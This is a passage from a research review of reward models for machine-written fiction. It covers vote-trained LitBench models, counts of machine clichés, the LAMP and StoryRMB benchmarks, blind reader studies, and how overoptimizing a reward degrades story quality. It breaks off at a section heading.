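Comparing the best of 64 stories with the worst should be the easiest test for a working reward model. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 64 are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average. Two stories picked at random are about 1.1 apart, so the gap in the study's pairs was roughly four times that of random pairs. Close pairs are hard even for people to judge. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), three annotators reached only fair agreement on 20 pairs of machine-written continuations that the researchers expected to differ least.

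A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the log-odds that a reader prefers the higher-scoring story grow in proportion to the gap in scores, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. If a gap of 4.7 standard deviations gives 56.4%, other comparisons would come out as follows:

| Comparison | Average gap, in standard deviations | Readers choosing the higher-scoring story |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 against worst of 64 | 4.7 | 56.4% |
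| Best of 64 against an average draft | 2.3 | 53.2% |
| Two random drafts | 1.1 | 51.5% |

The middle row matters most to a developer who uses best-of-n selection, because the alternative to keeping the top-scoring draft is keeping an ordinary one. By this estimate, about 53 in 100 readers would prefer the top-scoring of 64 drafts to an ordinary one, compared with 50 by chance.

The true relationship may not be so regular. The bottom-ranked stories might include drafts that stop halfway or ignore the prompt. The reward model could then be good at detecting failures but useless for choosing between competent stories. Or its errors could be concentrated among the top-ranked stories, because a search through 64 drafts also finds those the model overrates most. It would then do better on ordinary pairs than the table suggests. Also showing readers the middle-ranked story for each prompt would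 help distinguish these possibilities.

### Why 56% and 78% are not comparable

The reward model's 78% accuracy on human stories and 56% accuracy on machine stories measure different things, so the gap does not show that the model is less accurate on machine stories. On human stories, the model had to match a label that combined many readers' votes, and Fein and colleagues had discarded pairs with nearly equal vote counts. In the reader study, it had to match each reader's individual choice, including the choices of those in the minority.

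If 60% of readers prefer story A in every pair and the reward model always chooses A, the model matches the majority every time but agrees with individual readers only 60% of the time. No judge could do better. The table shows what 56.4% agreement would mean for different levels of agreement among readers, assuming they split in the same proportion on every pair.

| Readers' split on each pair | Highest possible agreement with individuals | Pairs in which the model matched the majority |
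|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 82% |
| 64 to 36 | 64% | 73% |
| 75 to 25 | 75% | 63% |
| 90 to 10 | 90% | 58% |

The general readers' agreement of 0.08 corresponds to a split of about 64 to 36. If Fein and colleagues' readers were similar, the reward model matched the majority in roughly 73% of pairs, which is much closer to the 78%. But that estimate is calculated from the 56.4%, whose interval of 50% to 63% gives a range of 51% to 95% of pairs. The 73% would also apply only to the pairs with the widest gaps in score, whereas the 78% covers all the pairs in the LitBench test set.

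Fein and colleagues could narrow this down with their existing data by counting the pairs in which most readers chose the top-ranked story. For a baseline for individual readers, they would need new data from the same crowd workers judging pairs of human-written stories.

### Does the result show that the model generalizes?

In the preprint, Fein and colleagues write that their study confirms that training on Reddit votes generalizes to new creative writing, though they see a 40% disagreement rate as evidence of room for improvement. In the final paper, they conclude that such models could guide future story-writing systems. A sceptic would answer that the model beat chance by six points on the easiest comparison available, that the confidence interval extends down to 50%, and that the stories came from two models by one company.

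The sceptic is right about the size of the effect the study demonstrates, but a complete failure to transfer is not the most likely explanation. A larger dataset also suggests some transfer. Fein and colleagues tested their model on 1,959 pairs from LM Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers and vote for the better one. The model matched the recorded preference in 1,053 pairs, or 53.75%. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval is 51.5% to 56.0%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance. These pairs are closer to everyday use because they did not come from the extremes of the model's own ranking, although Fein and colleagues caution that the LM Arena benchmark differs substantially from LitBench.

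Taken with StoryER's 0.343, these results make it likely that a model trained on votes for human stories learns something about which machine stories people prefer. They give little reason to trust the model's choice between two competent drafts. Even a better model could not eliminate the whole 40% disagreement rate, contrary to what the preprint implies, because readers disagree with one another and no model can agree with all of them.

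### No reader tests with 2026 models

No published study has asked readers whether a model trained on Reddit votes ranks stories by 2026 language models correctly. The nearest recent work leaves out either the readers or the vote-trained model:

- Raychev and colleagues trained story generators with judges derived from LitBench, but they checked the resulting stories with other language models.
- *EnGRICH* includes LitBench votes in its training data and uses the same 1,959 LM Arena pairs as a test. Those are existing comparisons, and the mixture of training data would make it hard to credit the votes for any success.
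- Xia and colleagues used an automatic evaluation to check the stories that their reward model selected.
- *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) did ask people whether large differences in score matched their preferences between stories. The scores came from a language model's estimates of how a reader responds as a story unfolds, with no connection to Reddit votes.

The LitBench project page lists head-to-head comparisons between story-writing models as "coming soon". These could supply the missing data if readers judged them and Fein and colleagues published the reward model's choices alongside the readers' judgments.

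A direct test would cost only about $4,300 in pay for readers. To distinguish 51.5% agreement on random pairs from 50%, researchers would need about 4,300 pairs of short stories, each judged by one reader. That is roughly nine times as many judgements as Fein and colleagues collected. The cost assumes five minutes per pair and their rate of $12 an hour.

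## Do vote-trained models penalize machine clichés?

A study of that size would show how often a vote-trained model picks the machine story that readers prefer, but not which features of machine prose cause its errors. The most obvious candidates are machine clichés, which are phrases, names, images and plot moves that language models use far more often than human writers do. By the gradient argument, a model can hardly learn to penalize these from votes on human stories. The few relevant measurements fit that prediction, but all of them mix clichés with other faults.

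### Counting clichés

The usual measure is a ratio of frequencies. For a word or phrase p, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compute

ρ(p) = (frequency of p in machine text) / (frequency of p in human text)

They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with Google's Gemma 3 12B and compared word and phrase frequencies with human frequencies from general word counts, Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg's books. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the generated writing as in the human sources. The sequence "heart hammered ribs", counted after removing small words such as "against", was 1,192 times as frequent. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were 6.3 times as common in some models' writing as in human writing.

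A huge ratio can come from a word that people hardly ever use, so the share of stories affected matters too. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories, using five variants of the request "write a story". At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. The same words are very rare in a collection of 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts:

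| Word | Share of machine stories | Share of human stories |
|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 0.09% |
| keeper | 48.1% | 0.28% |
| Elias | 26.5% | 0.02% |
| Mara | 16.7% | 0.04% |
| Elara | 13.1% | 0.001% |

Titles repeat as well. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 called 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Part of the gap comes from the requests, since Reddit's writers were answering specific premises, but Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

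These counts quantify the gradient argument. If the human rates held for LitBench's 50,309 training stories, about 43 would mention a lighthouse, nine would have a character named Elias, and probably none would have one named Elara. The model would learn little even from those 43, because when a premise involves a lighthouse, both stories in the pair have one.

Names are the easiest clichés to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. When no attempt was made to vary the names, more than a fifth of a model's named characters, on average, had that model's most common name. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of French babies.

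Human and machine stories differ less sharply in their plot habits. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published human stories with versions that five language models wrote from the same premises. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the machine stories and 52% of the human ones. Machine stories were also more likely to have no subplots (79% against 57%) and to convey emotion mainly through bodily sensation (81% against 38%). A classifier that used only narrative choices identified 278 machine stories almost as well after a model had edited out their stock phrasing and purple prose.

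A reward model could learn about these plot habits from votes, because human writers have them too. If Reddit stories resemble published ones, and two replies to the same prompt are independent, half of the pairs would differ in whether the narrator explains the theme, but fewer than one in 500 would differ in whether the story mentions a lighthouse.

A model trained on LitBench's votes may reward the machine habit of dwelling on characters' inner states. Russell and colleagues found that machine stories do this more than human ones, and detailed inner thoughts had the largest positive coefficient in the LitBench analysis. The model might do better with asides that break the fourth wall, which human writers use more than machines do and which LitBench's voters also liked.

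### What professional editors changed

A frequency ratio shows that a phrase is overused, but not that it harms the writing. For that, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, turned to people who edit prose. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B write 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction, averaging 205 words. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then improved the drafts, marking each passage they changed and giving a reason. The resulting corpus, LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), contains 8,035 edits in seven categories:

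| Fault | What it covers | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Misused words, unclear pronouns, too much passive voice | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences, missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Restating what the reader can infer | 18% |
| Cliché | Phrases and ideas worn out by overuse | 17% |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that interrupts the story | 17% for these three together |
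| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where a scene needs particulars | |
| Tense inconsistency | Accidental shifts between past and present | |

In one draft, a woman's realization that she is alone "settled over her like a heavy blanket". The editor marked this as a cliché and wrote instead that her mother would never come back. The models wrote such phrases despite being told to be original and avoid clichés.

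Editors often disagree about how to categorize a flaw, even when they mark the same passage. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the average overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.23 when the category also had to match. All three objected to numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called the phrase a cliché and the third called it redundant. A reward model could therefore give low scores to passages that editors dislike without having learned a category that closely matches "cliché".

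Writers preferred edited text to the original when they didn't know the origin of either. Twelve writers ranked an original draft, a version edited by another writer and a version edited by a language model. Across 600 rankings, where 1 is best, the writer-edited versions averaged about 1.5, the model-edited versions 2.0 and the originals 2.5.

### The Writing Quality benchmark

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), the same team later combined LAMP's test set with four other datasets to form the Writing Quality benchmark. Each of its 4,729 items is a pair of texts, and the task is to pick the better-written one.

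| Dataset | Texts compared | Source of the label | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style Mimic | A paragraph by an award-winning author and a student's imitation | Assumption that the author's is better | 200–400 |
| LAMP | A machine draft, a machine-edited version and a writer-edited version | Majority of three professional writers | 200–400 |
| Synthetic Mirror | A paragraph by an award-winning author and a machine version of it | Assumption that the author's is better | 200–400 |
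| Art or Artifice | A *New Yorker* story and three machine versions of it | Majority of three experts | 1,500–3,000 |
| LM Arena | Two language models' responses | Votes by the site's users | 200–2,500 |

Only Style Mimic has no machine text. Its human pairs come from 28 creative-writing students, who studied 20 samples of an author's work before trying to imitate it. For Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a paragraph from a summary of the original and a description of its style.

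### The vote-trained model's scores

Fein and colleagues ran their best vote-trained model on all five datasets and report the results in an appendix to the 2026 version of LitBench. These results are the most direct evidence on how such a model treats the faults of machine prose.

Every dataset in the benchmark except LM Arena lists each pair twice, once in each order. A Bradley-Terry model scores each text separately, so reversing the order cannot change which text scores higher, and the second copy adds no information. The intervals below therefore use the approximate number of distinct pairs rather than the listed counts.

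| Dataset | Correct | Score | Distinct pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style Mimic | 201 of 301 | 66.8% | 150 | 59% to 74% |
| LM Arena | 1,053 of 1,959 | 53.8% | 1,959 | 52% to 56% |
| Synthetic Mirror | 563 of 1,122 | 50.2% | 560 | 46% to 54% |
| LAMP | 578 of 1,210 | 47.8% | 605 | 44% to 52% |
| Art or Artifice | 68 of 144 | 47.2% | 72 | 36% to 59% |

Only the results on Style Mimic and LM Arena differ from chance. The true intervals are somewhat wider for datasets whose pairs share texts, especially Art or Artifice, which has only 12 premises. Its result could reflect either a fair amount of skill or a serious bias. The 19-point gap between Style Mimic and LAMP is too large to be due to chance (95% interval roughly 10 to 28 points).

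The model judged well when both texts were human, but no better than chance when professionals had corrected a machine's prose. Fein and colleagues' caution about LM Arena applies to all five datasets, which differ from LitBench in much more than who wrote the texts. These results therefore don't establish that the model overlooks machine clichés.

### Other explanations for the LAMP score

The texts in a LAMP pair tell nearly the same story, because an editor who tightens a paragraph leaves its events in place. The twists and punchlines that win votes on Reddit are therefore in both versions or in neither. The model also learned from complete stories averaging several hundred words, whereas LAMP's paragraphs are fragments, and about a fifth are non-fiction. A model might fail on LAMP simply because its training included few examples of small differences in wording.

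The audience may also matter. Reddit's voters might not mind phrases like "a heavy blanket of realization", in which case the model would be predicting their preferences correctly, and its predictions would differ only from professional writers' judgments. LM Arena is the only machine-written dataset where the model beat chance, and also the only one with votes from ordinary users. However, the model also did well on Style Mimic, where the label favours literary authors over trained students, which is evidence against this explanation.

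Models can learn to judge the LAMP pairs, since reward models trained on expert edits score above 70% on them. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 37.8% on LAMP, DeepSeek-R1 39.2% and OpenAI's o3 41.4%. These scores are all clearly below chance, so these general-purpose judges tended to favour the version that professional writers liked less. The vote-trained LitBench model did better, at 47.8%, and showed no clear preference for the less-liked version. Nobody has reported the score of its Llama backbone without vote training, so it is unclear whether training on votes explains the better result.

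A rough calculation shows how much of the result could be due to clichés. LAMP has 7.6 edits per paragraph, and 17% of them remove clichés, or about 1.3 per paragraph. If these edits are scattered at random, about 73% of the drafts contain at least one cliché that the writers removed. Where the experts preferred the writer's version to the original draft, a judge that only counted clichés, choosing the text with fewer and guessing when there was no difference, would be right about 86% of the time.

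Fein and colleagues do not break their score down by type of pair, and only a third of the LAMP pairs compare the original draft with the writer's version. But to reach even 70% on that third, the vote-trained model would have had to average 37% on the rest, so a strong, general penalty for clichés is unlikely. The model could still have a weak penalty, or a moderate one that an opposite preference cancelled out. For example, editors often cut a character's reflections as redundant exposition, while LitBench's votes favour stories with detailed inner thoughts. A model could mark a draft down for its clichés, mark it up for its introspection, and end up scoring near 50%.

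### A test that would isolate clichés

Scoring the same story with and without its stock phrases would separate these possibilities, but no published study has done this with a reward model trained on story votes.

The closest experiment comes from outside fiction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines how recent research papers on language processing add "rather than Y" to sentences that don't need it. The study gave four reward models three versions of each sentence: the original, one with the "rather than" clause replaced by a different clause of the same length, and one with the clause deleted. All four models scored the original above the version with the clause deleted, and the version with the replacement clause showed that length did not fully explain the preference. The models gave the most credit to "rather than" clauses that annoyed at least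 one human reader.

Those reward models were trained on people's choices between two responses, and the people also tended to favor the construction. This shows that a reward model can score text higher for containing a tic, but it does not show how a model trained on Reddit's stories would score "heart hammered against her ribs".

LAMP contains most of the material for a similar test on fiction. About 1,370 of its edits carry the cliché label, each with the text before and after. Researchers could apply only those edits and record how the vote-trained model's score changes. Chakrabarty and colleagues have already applied LAMP's edits one at a time to check a different reward model, so the procedure works. A third version of each paragraph, with the cliché replaced by plain wording of equal length, would control for the editors' habit of shortening. Researchers would also have to drop the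 edits that change the meaning, which make up about 30% of LAMP's edits other than deletions.

Whole stories would be harder to match. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes an attempt to build pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Raising the generator's randomness made the writing less predictable, but it damaged one story so badly that the story contradicted itself. The researchers read four sample pairs and found the ordinary story better and more creative in all of them. Replacing individual phrases by hand is slower but less likely to damage the plot.

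### A cliché is a property of many stories

Even if the test produced a reward model that judged each story exactly as a reader would, using it could still fill a website with clichés. "Elara" is a good name, and nothing inside one story shows that thousands of others use it. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive machine writing, similarly compares how often markers occur across many outputs, because a single occurrence does not make a text slop.

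One of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected opens with a lighthouse that "did not guide ships; it signaled to the stars". Suppose a reader values this opening at +1 the first time, 0 the second time and −1 every time after that, and always values an ordinary opening at 0. Suppose also that a policy writes two drafts for each of 1,000 prompts, and that the drafts in each pair are equally good except that one has the lighthouse opening.

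Now a large panel of readers who have never seen the opening judges each pair. Each reader chooses the lighthouse draft with probability σ(1), or 0.73, so the majority favours it all 1,000 times. None of these labels is mistaken. A reward model that learned them perfectly would keep the lighthouse draft for every prompt, and the finished collection would affect its readers as follows:

| Stories read | Value of lighthouse openings | Value of ordinary openings |
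|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −7 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −997 | 0 |

For someone who reads all 1,000 stories, a much better collection would use the opening once and begin the other 999 in ordinary ways. A model that scores one story at a time cannot identify that collection, because it adds the same +1 for the opening whether no other story has it or 999 do. Comparing two stories does not help, because the opening cancels out if both have it and gives an advantage to the one that has it if only one does. More careful labels for single stories would not help either, since the labels were already right. Online DPO has produced a shared opening line in practice.

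Measures of repetition need the whole collection as their input. Mozo Quesada and colleagues use the probability that two characters picked at random from a set of stories have the same name. If name i occurs c_i times among N characters, that probability is

Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The same formula works for openings. The result is 1 if all 1,000 stories share an opening, and 0.04 if 200 share one and the other 800 are all different. A single opening has no pair to compare, so the measure is zero by convention. The average for names across the models in the study was 7.3%. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses another measure of this kind, the share of word sequences that are distinct. In samples of about eight million words, 47% of three-word sequences were distinct in the machine text and 66% in the human text.

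One objection is that a reader's label for a single story also contains information about other stories they have read. Someone who has read hundreds of machine stories winces at the name Elara. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that experienced users often recognized machine text by its vocabulary, which they mentioned in 53.1% of their explanations, and sometimes by its recurring names, which they mentioned in 11.7%. One of LAMP's editors wrote to the researchers that "seem to", followed by a verb, was very common "in these excerpts", a pattern nobody could have noticed from one paragraph. Reddit's voters had read many stories too and may have penalized the forum's own overused twists, but hardly anyone voting before 2023 could have been tired of machine clichés.

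Labels from today's readers could therefore teach a reward model to penalize today's clichés, but the penalty would stay the same as new clichés replaced them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a simple version of this by forbidding each model to use its 20 most frequent names. The chance of two characters sharing a name fell to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining repetition came from names the models had begun to favour instead. Gemma, for example, began naming characters Hemlock. In the English stories, the share of names that appear in American birth records fell from 52% to 20% as the models used more invented names. Similarly, *SlopBench* found that six of its markers, including three of the best known, are now typically no more common in machine text than in human text.

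Keeping a running count of names across stories worked better. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' method, a model suggests several sets of names for each story, and a program rejects those that are already too common in the model's earlier output. This reduced the average chance of a shared name to 0.4%. Three annotators then compared individual stories from this method with ordinary ones, without knowing which was which. They found the new names more natural in six of the eight pairs where a majority had a preference, and tied on four more, a result that chance could easily produce. With so few pairs, the study could have missed a real preference, but readers who see two stories at a time have little opportunity to notice that a name has stopped recurring across thousands.

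## Choosing between a human story and a machine story

Replacing an overused name makes a machine-written story slightly more like a human one. Training can move a generator much further in that direction only if the reward rises as its stories become more like good human fiction. But Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models often favour machine-written stories over human ones.

How much harm this does depends on what earns the machine story its advantage. A flat bonus for machine prose cancels out between a policy's drafts, but a bonus that grows with the amount of machine style does not. Suppose the reward is a story's quality plus 2s, where s is 0 for human prose and 1 for typical machine prose:

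| Story | Quality | Machine style (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human story | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| First machine draft | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Second machine draft | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Online DPO would compare the two drafts and move the policy towards the second, which is both worse and less human. Testing human stories against machine stories can reveal a bonus without showing which kind it is. Either kind should concern a developer who filters a mixed pool of stories, because the filter would remove the human stories first.

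### The StoryRMB benchmark

StoryRMB, which Xia and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, contains 1,133 prompts with four stories each, one labeled "chosen" and three labeled "rejected". A judge is correct only if it ranks the chosen story first, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In 509 of the sets, the chosen story is a human-written one from r/WritingPrompts and language models wrote the other three. In the remaining 624, language models wrote all four.

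| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Language model | 66.3% |
| Grok-3 | Language model | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Language model | 53.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B | Reward model | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | Reward model | 32.7% |
| GRM 8B | Reward model | 31.1% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Reward model | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 24.3% |
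| WQRM | Reward model, expert edits | 24.0% |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | Reward model | 21.3% |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | Reward model | 18.7% |
| QRM 8B | Reward model | 14.9% |

Xia and colleagues trained their own model for this task, and it scored 75.0%. Most of the other reward models were built to rank a chatbot's answers on any subject. The exception is WQRM, which Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on the professional edits in LAMP. Its chance-level score may be due more to the length of the stories than to a poor ability to judge quality, since it was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words and StoryRMB's stories average 3,011. Its training pairs also compared a machine draft with an edited version of the same draft, so they included no stories that a person had written from scratch.

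Sampling error on 1,133 sets is about 2.5 points either way, too small to explain QRM's 14.9%. QRM must overrate something that the rejected stories tend to have, and fluency is a plausible candidate. Xia and colleagues sorted the sets by the quality in which the chosen story had its biggest lead, and eight of the 13 judges were most accurate when that quality was fluency. Skywork-Reward 27B, for example, was right on 40.0% of those sets but on only 22.8% of the sets where the biggest lead was in characters.

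A preference for sentences of similar length explains less. The stories ArmoRM picked scored 24% lower than the labelled winners on a statistical measure of how many sentences are very short or very long, yet ArmoRM was the most accurate of the general reward models. QRM's picks were within 1% of the winners on it, and QRM was the least accurate.

### Machine-only sets and sets with a human winner

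Xia and colleagues report that existing models did significantly worse when the chosen story was written by a human. They plot these results in a bar chart and give exact figures for one additional judge, an established method in which a language model scores each story. It was right on 94% of the sets with only machine-written stories and 54% of the sets where the chosen story was human-written.

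The 54% may look like a near tie between human and machine, but this was a choice among four stories. If the three machine stories are equally strong, the Bradley-Terry formula extends to

P(human story first) = p_h / (p_h + 3p_m)

where p_h is the strength of the human story and p_m that of each machine story. At 54%, p_h is about 3.5 times p_m, so this judge would choose the human story over a single machine rival 78% of the time. It is less accurate on the human sets, but it does not favour machine stories.

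Some of the general reward models probably prefer machine-written stories to human ones. GRM was right on 31.1% of all sets. If it was right on half of the machine-only sets, it ranked the human story first in only about 8% of the sets that included one. By the same formula, it would then choose the human story over a single machine story about one time in five.

### How the human stories became the right answers

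The researchers labelled the machine-only sets and the human sets differently, which may account for part of the gap in accuracy. For the machine-only sets, they had four language models score the stories. In 394 sets the models largely agreed, so the researchers averaged the scores into a ranking and asked annotators to confirm it. When an annotator could not decide, they kept the models' ranking. In the other 230 sets, annotators ranked the stories themselves. About 63% of the machine-only labels therefore started as rankings by language models, which gives an advantage to any judge that is also a language model.

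For the human sets, Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was the best of the four, citing the quality control on r/WritingPrompts and their own removal of stories under 100 words. The annotators, who had studied English at university, only had to verify this or mark the set "unsure". They confirmed 509 of the 600 sets (85%), and the team dropped the rest. As described, the procedure gave annotators no way to record that a machine story was better.

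The generators were instructed to write like "a thoughtful novelist, not an AI", so the machine stories were not careless work, and an 85% confirmation rate is some evidence that the human stories were good. It would be stronger evidence if the annotators had chosen freely among four unlabelled stories. Instead, they were asked to verify that the human story was best, so they presumably knew which one it was, and that knowledge can change a judgement. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who tended to think less of creative writing when they were told that AI had produced it.

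Not every study finds this penalty. In *Know Your Author* (2026), stories labelled as human had an average rating of 4.72, compared with 4.52 for those labelled as AI and 4.37 for those without a label, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But with only about 250 participants, the 95% interval for the gap between the human and AI labels runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.6, so the result is compatible with either no penalty or a modest one.

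### No vote-trained model on StoryRMB

None of the 13 judges was trained on LitBench's votes. Xia and colleagues cite LitBench as a foundation for work on story preferences, but they do not test a model trained on it in their additional experiments either. Their finding concerns general reward models and prompted language models, so it is not evidence that vote-trained models favour machine prose.

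Fein and colleagues report that a vote-trained model scored at chance on Synthetic Mirror's pairs of human and machine paragraphs. This is the closest measurement for such a model, and it suggests that the model doesn't strongly favor either kind of author, at least in short passages. Language models that weren't trained on votes seem to have a stronger lean. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that language models did especially badly on pairs of human and machine text. In one example, a language model rated a machine-written paragraph above one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, praising the machine's version as "tighter and more focused" and criticizing Ernaux's descriptions as literal.

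Raychev and colleagues had most of what a direct test requires. They checked their story-writing policies on the prompts from 1,000 LitBench pairs and kept the higher-voted human story for each prompt as a fixed reference. However, they published ratings for successive versions of the policies, not how often a vote-trained judge chose a policy's story over the human one. Anyone repeating the comparison should also change the judge's instructions, which say that two AI models wrote the replies.

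Running a LitBench model on StoryRMB would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret. LitBench excluded stories over 2,048 tokens, and a typical StoryRMB story is longer. A low score could come from the unfamiliar length or from a preference for machine prose.

### Blind choices by trained and general readers

StoryRMB counts an error whenever a reward model chooses a machine story over the human one. Many readers make the same choice when they do not know who wrote each story.

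*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* provides the most detailed evidence. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and writers from leading creative-writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers with creative-writing training and general readers then made 10,920 blind judgements between a human excerpt and a machine one. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors and repeated the comparison.

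The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so it equals the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the machine excerpt. For trained readers judging the prompted models, the ratio was 0.13. Its square root is 0.36, so the machine excerpt won 0.36/1.36, or 27%, of the time. The same conversion gives the 58% and 70% win rates that the researchers report for the fine-tuned models.

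| Source of the machine excerpt | Chosen for writing quality by trained readers | Chosen for writing quality by general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The trained readers objected to the prompted models' style more than to machine authorship. The more confidently an AI detector flagged a prompted excerpt, the less likely they were to choose it, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. Fine-tuning cut the share of machine excerpts that the detector flagged from 97% to 3%, and the trained readers' preference reversed. General readers did not penalize detectable machine prose in either condition. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), some writers who learned they had preferred machine text began to question their criteria for good writing.

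Other studies of general readers had similar results. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence invited visitors to his blog to rate eight fantasy stories of about 350 words and guess who wrote them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that they could not reliably tell human from machine and preferred the machine stories. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that there were 964 raters, and that people wrote four of the stories and ChatGPT-5 wrote the other four. These volunteers read short fantasy online for pleasure, so they may resemble r/WritingPrompts voters more than the paid participants in other studies do.

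Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University recruited 1,682 adults, each of whom read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that readers often rated the ChatGPT stories higher. The researchers sometimes gave readers false information about the author, so the study was not strictly blind. The preference for machine stories was strongest among people who wrongly believed a person had written them, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026).

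The number of readers makes some of these studies look more precise than they are. If the appeal of individual stories varies with a standard deviation of d, the difference between the averages of three human and three machine stories has a standard error of 0.82d, even with a million readers. With four of each, as in Lawrence's test, it is 0.71d. In Farrell's *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026), 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia, so the result depends heavily on which Moravia story they read. The excerpt study is more convincing on this point because it covers 50 authors.

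Trained and general readers also appear to look for different things. *The Reader is the Metric* identifies a group of mostly lay readers who give most weight to readability and a rich vocabulary. Language models easily produce text with both, which helps explain why critics can rank a novelist's stories above GPT-4's while ordinary readers in other comparisons tend to prefer machine-written stories.

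### The right choice for a voters' reward

These preferences change what a low StoryRMB score means. If general readers also chose a machine story over a human one 57% of the time on StoryRMB, the formula for four stories implies that they would rank the human story first in about 20% of the sets, below the 25% expected by chance. If trained readers chose the machine story 27% of the time, they would rank the human one first in about 48%. A reward model that matched general readers' preferences would therefore look biased on this benchmark, and one that scored 85% would match the label far more often than even trained readers might.

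Reddit's voters probably resemble the general readers more than the trained ones, so a model that represents their preferences should sometimes prefer the machine's story. It is unclear how often, partly because the human writing would be different. LitBench's stories come from amateurs, but each had already pleased at least ten readers, whereas the excerpts came from trained writers imitating someone else's style. Appel, Malecki and colleagues' design is more relevant in one respect, because they asked ChatGPT and 100 students to write stories from similar prompts.

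The votes also came from readers who had good reason to think a person had written the story. A reward model's only input is the text, so it gives the same score whether or not readers will learn that a machine wrote it. Even if that score correctly predicted the preferences of readers who don't know who wrote the story, it could overestimate how well the story would do on a site that labels machine fiction.

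A reward model that accurately represents general readers could still be the wrong choice for a developer who wants to satisfy trained readers, because it would be unlikely to penalize the style that trained readers dislike.

Researchers could measure a reward model's bias relative to voters by showing r/WritingPrompts readers unlabelled pairs, each with a popular human story and a machine story for the same prompt. If readers chose the machine story in 57% of pairs and the reward model scored it higher in 80%, the model would have a bias of 23 percentage points towards machine stories. If both figures were 57%, researchers would still need to check whether the machine story came out ahead in the same pairs for the readers and the model.

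## What happens when the reward trains a story generator

A biased reward model does limited harm while a developer only uses it to choose among finished stories. Once the developer uses its scores to train a story generator, the generator produces more high-scoring stories, including kinds that the reward model overrates. If training continues long enough, this can lead to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while quality by another measure falls.

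Selection alone has a mild form of the problem. Suppose a story's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, and each varies across a policy's drafts with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 64 drafts will score about 3.3 above average. Quality accounts for half of that, or 1.7, and a lucky error for the rest. If both follow a bell curve, then in general

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

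A developer who trusted the score would expect twice the improvement that readers got, but the chosen story would still be much better than an ordinary draft. Under this formula, stricter selection never makes the stories worse.

Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy changes. In the earlier example of introspective passages, the reward model gives 0.4 for each passage, but readers' enjoyment peaks at three:

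| Introspective passages | Reward | Readers' enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | −1.6 |

A policy that trains on this reward first improves and then gets steadily worse, and nothing in the reward marks the turning point.

### Proxy and gold judges

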